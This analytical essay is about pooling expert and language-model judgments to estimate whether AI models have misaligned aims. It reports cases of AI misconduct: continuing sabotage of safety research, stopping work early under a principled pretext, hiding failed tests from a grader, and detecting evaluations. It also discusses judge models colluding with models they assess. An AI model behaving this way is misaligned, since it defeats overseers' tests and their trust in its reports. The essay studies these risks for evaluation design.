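In some remedies, the organisers adjust for correlation between experts' errors when they calculate the panel's result. This can make the panel's stated uncertainty more realistic, but it can't show in which direction the panel is wrong.

Organisers can start by counting a group of experts who give very similar answers as one expert. In Meyer and Booker's study of 31 experts, five had highly correlated answers across eight similar questions. Meyer and Booker repeatedly resampled the answers to one question to see how much the median varied. Leaving out those five made the median noticeably less certain, while leaving out five uncorrelated experts had little effect. They recommended replacing the five with a single expert who gives their average answer, so that counting one opinion five times doesn't make the panel look surer than it is.

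A more elaborate method models the dependence between the experts' errors. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* developed an early version, in which these errors have a joint normal distribution. Meyer and Booker illustrate it with three experts who estimate the cost of an earthquake-proof valve at $60,000, $62,000 and $70,000, with standard deviations of $6,000, $5,000 and $7,000. If the experts are independent, the combined estimate is about $63,200, with a standard deviation of $3,400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate is $62,200 and the standard deviation rises to $4,600.

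With a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate falls to about $59,700, lower than any of the three experts' estimates. The formula gives the least certain expert a negative weight, because at that correlation the expert's answer is mainly useful as a sign of the error all three share. The negative weight makes sense if the correlation is 0.8, but organisers rarely know the correlation that accurately.

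Copulas allow for distributions that aren't normal. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. Organisers can therefore keep each expert's own distribution and add an assumption about how the experts' errors go together. Kallen and Cooke used one called Frank's copula, which for two experts is

*C*(*u*, *v*) = log_α[1 + (α^*u* − 1)(α^*v* − 1) / (α − 1)].

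Here *u* and *v* are the probabilities that each expert's error is below some chosen level, and *C* is the probability that both are. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean stronger dependence. For the panel on radioactive material, α was about 0.0012. At that value, two experts who each had a 5% chance of giving a very low estimate would have a 1.3% chance of both doing so, compared with 0.25% if they were independent.

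On that panel, the copula method scored 0.0001 for statistical accuracy, far worse than the 0.15 for a pool with equal weights. On the panel about Dutch office rents, it scored 0.02 against 0.12. In both cases its distributions were much narrower than the pool's, so a method meant to allow for dependence still produced more overconfident results than simple averaging. Kallen and Cooke explain that the method behaves much like a geometric mean, so a single expert who gives a value almost no probability can nearly rule it out for the whole panel. They used the same average correlation for every pair of experts and expected that other copulas might do better.

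Organisers could instead widen the final range by judgment. *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion* (Meyer and Booker, 1990) suggests broad ranges as an alternative to models that require estimates of the experts' miscalibration and correlation. For example, if a panel's pooled credence is 2% and the organisers think the shared error in its log odds has a standard deviation of 1, a 90% range would run from about 0.4% to 10%.

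Widening the range can also change the decision. Anyone who needs a single probability has to average over the range, and that average is about 3% instead of 2% because the true figure could be further above 2% than below it. But the wider range only allows for an unknown mistake, and if the evidence supported 30%, both figures would be far too low.

### Asking experts to predict each other's answers

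Another remedy can move the estimate as well as its range. In Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, each person gives their own best estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's. The simplest version of their method, minimal pivoting, adds to the average estimate the difference between it and the average prediction:

pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction).

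Suppose everyone sees the same ten flips of a coin, seven of them heads, and each person also sees ten private flips. The coin is fair, so the private samples average five heads. People who weigh all twenty flips equally will estimate the chance of heads at 60% on average. They know that the others also saw the seven heads but have to guess what the others saw privately, so their predictions of the others' estimates stay closer to the shared sample and average 65%. Minimal pivoting subtracts the 5-point difference from the average estimate, giving 55%, which halves the error.

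Palley and Soll tested the method in a coin experiment of this kind. Three experiments in Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, two of them on real-world forecasts, suggest that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the simple average. Rilling (2024) proposes a stronger correction in *Neutral Pivoting*, and *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* uses the predictions to weight people's estimates.

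When people choose between answers, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) recommends a related rule, which selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If four of ten panellists said that a model had misaligned aims, and the panel had expected only two to say so, the rule would select "yes" against the majority. The rule can bring out specialised knowledge when the few who have it know that the others don't.

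Pivoting can therefore reduce a bias that comes from shared evidence, as long as the experts' private evidence is sound. It does much less to correct a shared mistake in interpreting evidence. If everyone in the coin example also misread their private flips as 70% heads, they would answer 70% and expect everyone else to do the same, so the method would have no difference between answers and predictions to use. The same would happen with experts who had all learned to trust audits too much.

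Minimal pivoting is also less suited to small probabilities. In the coin experiment, Palley and Soll found that it tended to help most when the coin's true chance of heads was near 50%, and less when it was near 0% or 100%. If a panel's average credence is 2% and its average prediction is 5%, the formula gives −1%.

### Bringing in different assumptions

Booker and Meyer's finding about assumptions suggests asking for those separately. Suppose all the experts take for granted that the model behaved in the audit as it does in real use, and their pooled credence in misaligned aims is 2%. The organisers could ask for the probability that this assumption is false, and for a second credence if it is. If the answers are 25% and 20%, the overall credence should be

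0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%.

Asking the experts to state their assumptions reduces their shared bias if they had given a shared assumption too little thought. The organisers can also put the assumption to people who know more about it, or test it with an experiment. But the experts can only state assumptions they know they are making. Someone from outside the field might notice others by reading the experts' reasons and asking what would have to be true for each step to work.

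Organisers can also choose experts who use different methods. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Hogarth which shows that a weaker expert can be more useful than a stronger one. Suppose the first expert's answers correlate with the truth at 0.6. If a second, equally good expert's answers correlate with the first's at 0.8, the average of the two correlates with the truth at 0.63. If the second expert's answers instead correlate with the truth at only 0.5, but with the first expert's at 0.2, the average correlates with the truth at 0.71.

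Including experts who use different methods can directly reduce a shared bias. In the earlier example, the correct answer was 10%, but the panel's estimate was 2.2% when everyone overstated the strength of a clean audit as evidence by a factor of five. If only half the panel made that error and the rest judged the audit correctly, an equally weighted log-odds pool would give 4.7%. The organisers could also see from the disagreement that there was something to investigate. However, a new method may have a worse bias of its own, so using a different method isn't enough reason to include someone.

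*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of how people estimate correlations, found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than having each expert use more methods. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* argues for training experts in ways that make their opinions relatively independent. Training people this way could take years, and organisers usually have to choose from those already in the field.

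### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand how each possible result would change their minds. Panellist A at first thought the audit would catch nine in ten cases of misaligned aims, while Panellist I thought it would catch four in ten. They could commission ten new model organisms and agree to count how many the audit caught. It would catch at least seven about 99% of the time if Panellist A was right, but only about 5% of the time if Panellist I was right.

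This can reduce a bias that only one side has, because that side has agreed in advance on what would count against its view. It works less well when no test will give a result soon. The worried and sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks discussing existential risk from AI still disagreed widely at the end, mostly about events decades away.

Even with a quick test, experts A and I would both assume that an audit which finds planted aims will also find aims that arise in ordinary training. If that assumption is wrong, the test could lead them to agree on a figure that is too low. To expose the mistake, the organisers would have to include someone who rejects the assumption and let that person help design the test.

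## What AI evaluators have in common, and panels of language models

People who assess AI models often work from the same material. The developer decides which version of a model outsiders can test, for how long, and which records they can see. Only a few groups do this work, and they share software, worry about similar scenarios and read each other's papers. If one of them is wrong, the others could easily be wrong in the same way.

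Language models now do much of the testing too. They write scenarios, play the users and score the transcripts. Some researchers also propose language-model panels, whose members are runs of a language model instead of people.

### What outside testers share

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests by outside bodies. The company gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) an early version of the model and let it choose what to test. AISI simulated a job as a research agent inside an AI company, where the model had chances to sabotage safety research. The model never did so of its own accord. When AISI inserted invented earlier steps in which the model had already begun the sabotage, the model actively continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. Another outside body, Andon Labs, had the model run a simulated retail business and saw no clear cases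 of the misconduct reported for some other recent models.

For part of its work, AISI used Petri, an open-source package in which one language model generates situations for the model being tested and other models score what happens. Anthropic released Petri, and the non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains it. AISI also built its own set-up for sabotage tests on top of Petri, and Anthropic's internal audit works similarly. A weakness in this style of testing could therefore affect the results of all these tests.

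Some evidence points to such a weakness. Opus 4.8 readily rated Anthropic's fully simulated sessions as less realistic than real ones. AISI found that the model, when asked, could reliably tell AISI's tests from real use, and could tell real data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. If the model behaves better in situations that look artificial, the results from Anthropic, Meridian and AISI would all be too reassuring.

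Their threat models also overlap. AISI concentrated on sabotage of safety research, and AISI and Meridian looked mainly for attempts to compromise safety measures when they read some of the Petri transcripts. Anthropic added 23 scenarios to its own audit, based on real sessions that gave the model good opportunities to undermine the company and its safety work. These tests are sensible because AI companies already use models for research, but all the evaluators might miss an aim that appeared mainly elsewhere, such as in advice to a government.

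The same outside bodies also test successive models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 listed AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs as outside testers of alignment, and two of the three tested Opus 4.8. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its tests of earlier Claude models as part of an "ongoing collaboration" with Anthropic. Repeated access lets testers learn what to look for, but they learn it from one developer's models and, like METR in its reviews, depend on that developer for much of the evidence.

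Researchers who estimate AI risks also form a small circle. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Three of its authors, Malcolm Murray, Henry Papadatos and Jakub Kryś, had also worked on studies that asked human experts how much AI helps with cyberattacks. Steve Barrett, who led one of those studies, also led an early attempt to replace the experts with language models. Ideas can spread easily between such projects, but this overlap doesn't show that the researchers make the same mistakes. In Booker and Meyer's studies, experts' methods and assumptions explained their similar answers better than their backgrounds did.

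### Claude as the judge of Claude

The assessment of Opus 4.8 produced far more text than people could read. It drew on over a hundred hours of expert time, but the review of training alone covered several hundred thousand transcripts. A hundred hours spread over 300,000 transcripts is just over a second each. Models did most of the reading, and many of them were other versions of Claude.

| Part of the assessment | Material | Models that did the testing or judging |
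|---|---|---|
| Review of training | Several hundred thousand transcripts | Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated how concerning they were |
| Main behavioural audit | About 2,600 sessions | Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 ran the sessions |
| Adherence to Claude's constitution | About 1,000 transcripts | Opus 4.7 scored them |
| Petri comparison | 346 scenarios | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran the sessions; Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them |
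| Check of the written assessment | A near-final draft and internal messages | Mythos Preview |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from the same company and probably reason in similar ways, so a good score may reflect that similarity rather than show that either model behaves as intended. For example, Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. A judge that had learned the same habit in training might accept the excuse.

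Anthropic acknowledges that its scores for adherence to the constitution may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but doesn't think this explains much of Opus 4.8's strong result. It cites a test in which models scored transcripts of an AI agent that sometimes misbehaved. The researchers told the judge either that Claude had written the transcript or that another AI had. Opus 4.7 was more lenient when told the transcript was Claude's, by at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable favouritism, which will matter if it judges the next model.

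This test changed only the name on the transcript, so it measures favouritism but can't detect shared reasoning. A judge that never favours Claude could still overlook a fault because it has the same fault. To test for this, researchers could have people mark the faults in a set of transcripts, then check whether Claude judges miss the faults typical of Claude more often than other companies' models do.

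Mythos Preview's review of the written assessment illustrates both sides of the argument. It wrote that the draft was "broadly accurate and candid", but that none of the evaluations specifically tested whether the model being assessed was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. But Anthropic had to tell Mythos Preview not to look at earlier reviews, because without that instruction it found its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one.

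### How much the other judges help

The Petri comparison is the best reply to the objection. It averaged scores given by models from three companies, and Opus 4.8 still did better than the other publicly available models on nearly every measure. If Opus 4.7 had been 0.4 points too lenient, the average would have moved by only about 0.13. AISI's sabotage tests and Andon Labs' business simulation also gave reassuring results.

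A judge's leniency matters less when it is comparing two versions of Claude. If Opus 4.7 scores every Claude model half a point too high, the difference between any two of them will still be right. The difference will be wrong if the judge is most lenient towards the model most like itself. Even a fair comparison doesn't show whether the better model is good enough.

Different tools have also produced different answers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more likely than other recent models to say it was being tested, while the Petri results suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. Anthropic also examined the model's internals and found signs that the model was sometimes thinking about how its work would be graded without writing this down, which reading more transcripts might never have revealed.

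Adding judges from other companies helps less if their models make the same mistakes as Claude. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public sets of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, at least about double the baseline. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. An organiser who picks the best judge from each company may therefore get less variety than expected.

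*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) directly measured the correlation between models' errors in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were known. The error on each question was the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and almost the same after leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If the three Petri judges' errors were this correlated, the three would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges.

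However, the 0.77 correlation doesn't measure only shared mistakes. Two people who give a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin will always have identical errors, though neither has done anything wrong. Spiro says correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared mistake.

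### Measuring shared error among people

None of these assessments measures how closely the errors of human alignment evaluators are correlated. Organisers could measure this by adapting Spiro's method to models whose aims they know. Evaluators would privately state a credence for each model before any discussion. To get each evaluator's error, the organisers would subtract 1 from the credence if the model had a planted aim and 0 if it didn't.

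To avoid the coin-toss problem, the organisers should calculate the correlations separately for models with planted aims and models without them. If two evaluators give low credences to the same few misaligned models and high credences to the others, the same features of those few models have probably misled both. The organisers should also check the average error in each group of models, to catch any mistake that affects every model equally.

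They could then vary what the evaluators share. Some pairs might receive the same file while others gather their own evidence, and some might work for the same employer. If the correlation fell sharply when evaluators gathered their own evidence, a real panel would gain more from wider access to the model than from more members.

The estimates would be rough. In the pilot of 60 models described earlier, about 42 would have no planted aim. If two evaluators' errors on those 42 had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% range would run from about 0.23 to 0.70. A panel of ten would be equivalent to 3.3 independent experts at the low end of that range and 1.4 at the high end. Averaging over many pairs would narrow the range only somewhat, because all the pairs would be judging the same models.

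### Fifty experts from one model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built a Delphi panel from a single language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They created 50 simulated experts and assigned each of them one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a futurist specialising in technology. They also set the model to answer more randomly than usual to encourage variety.

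The panel had up to five rounds of estimates and feedback, but stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final result was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers varied less between rounds. Barrett and colleagues consider such experts more reliable, but this rule gives the most weight to an expert that ignores the others.

The test used 100 Metaculus questions that appeared after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus users, even though the users sometimes had more than six months of extra news. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when the simulated experts disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

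However, the panel's answers were less extreme than the users', so they may have been well calibrated without being very informative. A hundred questions is also a small sample for checking calibration. In Spiro's larger set of questions, Metaculus users had an average Brier penalty of 0.084, about half the best language model's 0.161. Those models were different from the panel's and answered individually, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to think that language models forecast better than experienced people.

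Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to judge eight doubts about a safety argument on cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. This is the closest any language-model panel described here has come to estimating misaligned aims, but the question wasn't about a particular model.

The 19% estimate had a standard deviation of 5 points over ten runs. This measures how much the estimate varies between runs. If GPT-4o-mini had learned something false about scheming, the estimate could be just as stable and still be far from the truth.

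### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested more capable models in *Scalable Delphi*. Their panels have five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another run of the model acts as mediator and summarises the arguments between rounds. The panels are meant to estimate quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker would succeed.

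Because those quantities have no known values, Lorenz and Fritz checked the panels on three published cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results and descriptions of the agents and tasks, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' rates.

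Correlation alone can be misleading, since estimates that were always 20 points too high would correlate perfectly with the truth. The small average errors rule out such a bias here. But on one benchmark, the high correlation came partly from knowing that some types of task are harder than others. Within each type, the correlation averaged only 0.71.

Most of the panels' skill depended on having the names of the agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The panels seem to have used information they already had about each AI model's capability to place the missing score among the others. That is a reasonable way to estimate ability, because a model that is good at one hacking task is usually good at another.

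A panel judging a new model's aims would have no list of other models' true aims to compare it with. Its estimates would also need to be more precise, because an error of five percentage points hardly matters for a success rate of 60% but makes an estimate useless for telling a 2% chance of misaligned aims from a 6% chance. The panellists' ranges of plausible values were also often too narrow, and contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

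These accuracy tests used a single round, so they don't show whether the simulated discussion helps. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared their panels with human ones. In a study by Murray and colleagues, two human panels' estimates of how likely criminals were to develop malware with an AI model's help differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of one of those panels on average, and Opus 4.1's were within 12.8 points of the same panel. For Greenland and Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human panel's 120. The correct answers aren't known yet in either case, so these comparisons show only how closely the models match expert opinion, which may be wrong.

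### What a role changes

Giving a language model a role changes its prompt but not what it learned in training. A "malware analyst" and a "compliance officer" run on the same model therefore have the same knowledge and many of the same misconceptions, whereas two people with those jobs would have years of different experience.

Suppose all runs of a model share an error on a question with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and roles and randomness add independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. One run's total error has a standard deviation of about 11.2 points. Averaging 50 runs reduces it only to √(100 + 25/50), or about 10.0. Yet the runs' answers would differ by only about 5 points, so the panel would meet Barrett's condition for consensus in the first round.

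Lorenz and Fritz measured the effect of roles in a study of ransomware. In the first round, answers differed on average by 2.4 points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the mediated discussion, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing all five specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the panels' answers by only two or three points.

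Using different models doesn't always help either. One question was about how much ransomware victims pay when they do pay. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in the GPT-5.1 panel, and four of the five in the Opus 4.1 panel, began by multiplying the two figures to get $165,000 per attack. They made the same mistake even though they had different roles and the models came from two companies.

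### Agreement on 10%

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers.

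Part of the difference comes from averaging five runs for each model, which reduces random variation. Judging by the study's figures for variation between runs, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because all 241 could share the same error. Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent, since the models were probably trained on published surveys and experts' estimates, and companies have shaped how they answer. The models referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, perhaps because they share more training data.

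Averaging also helps little when the answers are close together. For the models, the average answer's Brier penalty is only about 0.002 lower than a typical answer's, compared with 0.05 lower for the researchers.

The researchers disagreed widely, which shows that people who work in AI don't all share one view of its dangers. We can infer less from this about the much smaller group that tests models for misaligned aims. A panel drawn from two or three organisations could be nearly as uniform in its views as the language models, and its organisers would not know unless they recorded everyone's views before the discussion.

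Adding language models to a human panel could count some people's opinions twice, first in their own answers and then in the models' imitation of them. The human members might also consult a language model before they answer. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. Users' forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear effect after accounting for both moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its forecasters were unusually skilled, so they had less reason to copy a model.

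### When the panel is related to the model

A panel made from a model's own family might share its aims as well as its faults. If a developer's training has given several of its models an unwanted aim that they have learned to hide, a judge from the same family could have a reason to call a dangerous model safe. Anthropic tested for favouritism partly because Claude might collude, intentionally or not, with the model it was judging.

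This would make the panel least reliable when the answer matters most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has misaligned aims, and an unrelated panel would detect them 80% of the time, with no false alarms. If that panel finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.2%. Now suppose a related panel is equally skilled, but if the model has misaligned aims, there is a 50% chance that the panel shares them and keeps quiet. The related panel would detect misaligned aims only 40% of the time, so if it finds nothing, the chance should fall only to about 6.3%.

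Seed questions might not reveal that a panel of models related to the target is protecting it. Such a panel could correctly identify planted aims in dozens of other models, because it would have no reason to protect them. Performance weights would then favour the panel that was least trustworthy on the target question.

The model being judged may also try to influence an automated judge. Anthropic reports a case in which a language-model grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and kept telling the model to continue because some tests had failed. Opus 4.8 concluded that the grader was mistaken, stopped writing the word "failed", and produced a large amount of successful test output to push the earlier failures out of the part the grader read. This behavior was very rare and was aimed at completing the task, but a model with a hidden aim could do the same.

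Related judges have some advantages. A developer can give its own models access to confidential records that it would not send to a competitor, and its most capable model may be the best investigator available. In the audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic checked whether changing the investigator would reverse any significant differences between models, and found that it reversed none. Both investigators were versions of Claude, so this tested the stability of the results better than their accuracy.

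### What cheap repetition can do

The strongest reasons for using language-model panels are practical. Lorenz and Fritz write that a three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A major study of five US nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and several years. By contrast, Kauk started all 3,330 of his queries on one day. A developer that produces a new model version every few weeks can't assemble ten specialists each time, so it may have to choose between a language-model panel and no panel.

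Organisers can also repeat the exercise with language models after changing one thing, whereas people would remember what they read the first time. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. When they added recent measurements to the ice-sheet exercise, its estimates fell by 11% to 28%. For a panel on a model's aims, organisers could remove the audit report or the measurements of the model's internals and see how much the panel's credence changed. METR had asked Anthropic which evidence was critical to its verdict, and this would be one way to answer.

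A language-model panel could also answer hundreds of seed questions, whereas 60 would take a person more than a week of full-time work. That would make it much easier to test whether the panel can judge aims. But someone would still have to build enough models with known aims and keep the answers out of the panel's training data. Spiro judged that the language models had probably seen the answers to 27% of the forecasting questions.

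Repeating a procedure doesn't always give the same answer. In Kauk's study, only 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between the models and their settings, and the rest was random. Averaging five runs raised that share to 85%, so more runs can remove most of the randomness with little extra effort.

Barrett and colleagues suggest combining language models with human forecasters, who can contribute recent information and their own judgment. For a panel on a model's aims, organisers could first run a language-model panel to find ambiguous questions and see which evidence matters most, then ask people for the credences. If the organisers also publish the language models' answers, they should use models from several developers, preferably excluding the developer of the model being judged, and show each model's answer separately. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement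 between models and the spread of answers before discussion were better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.
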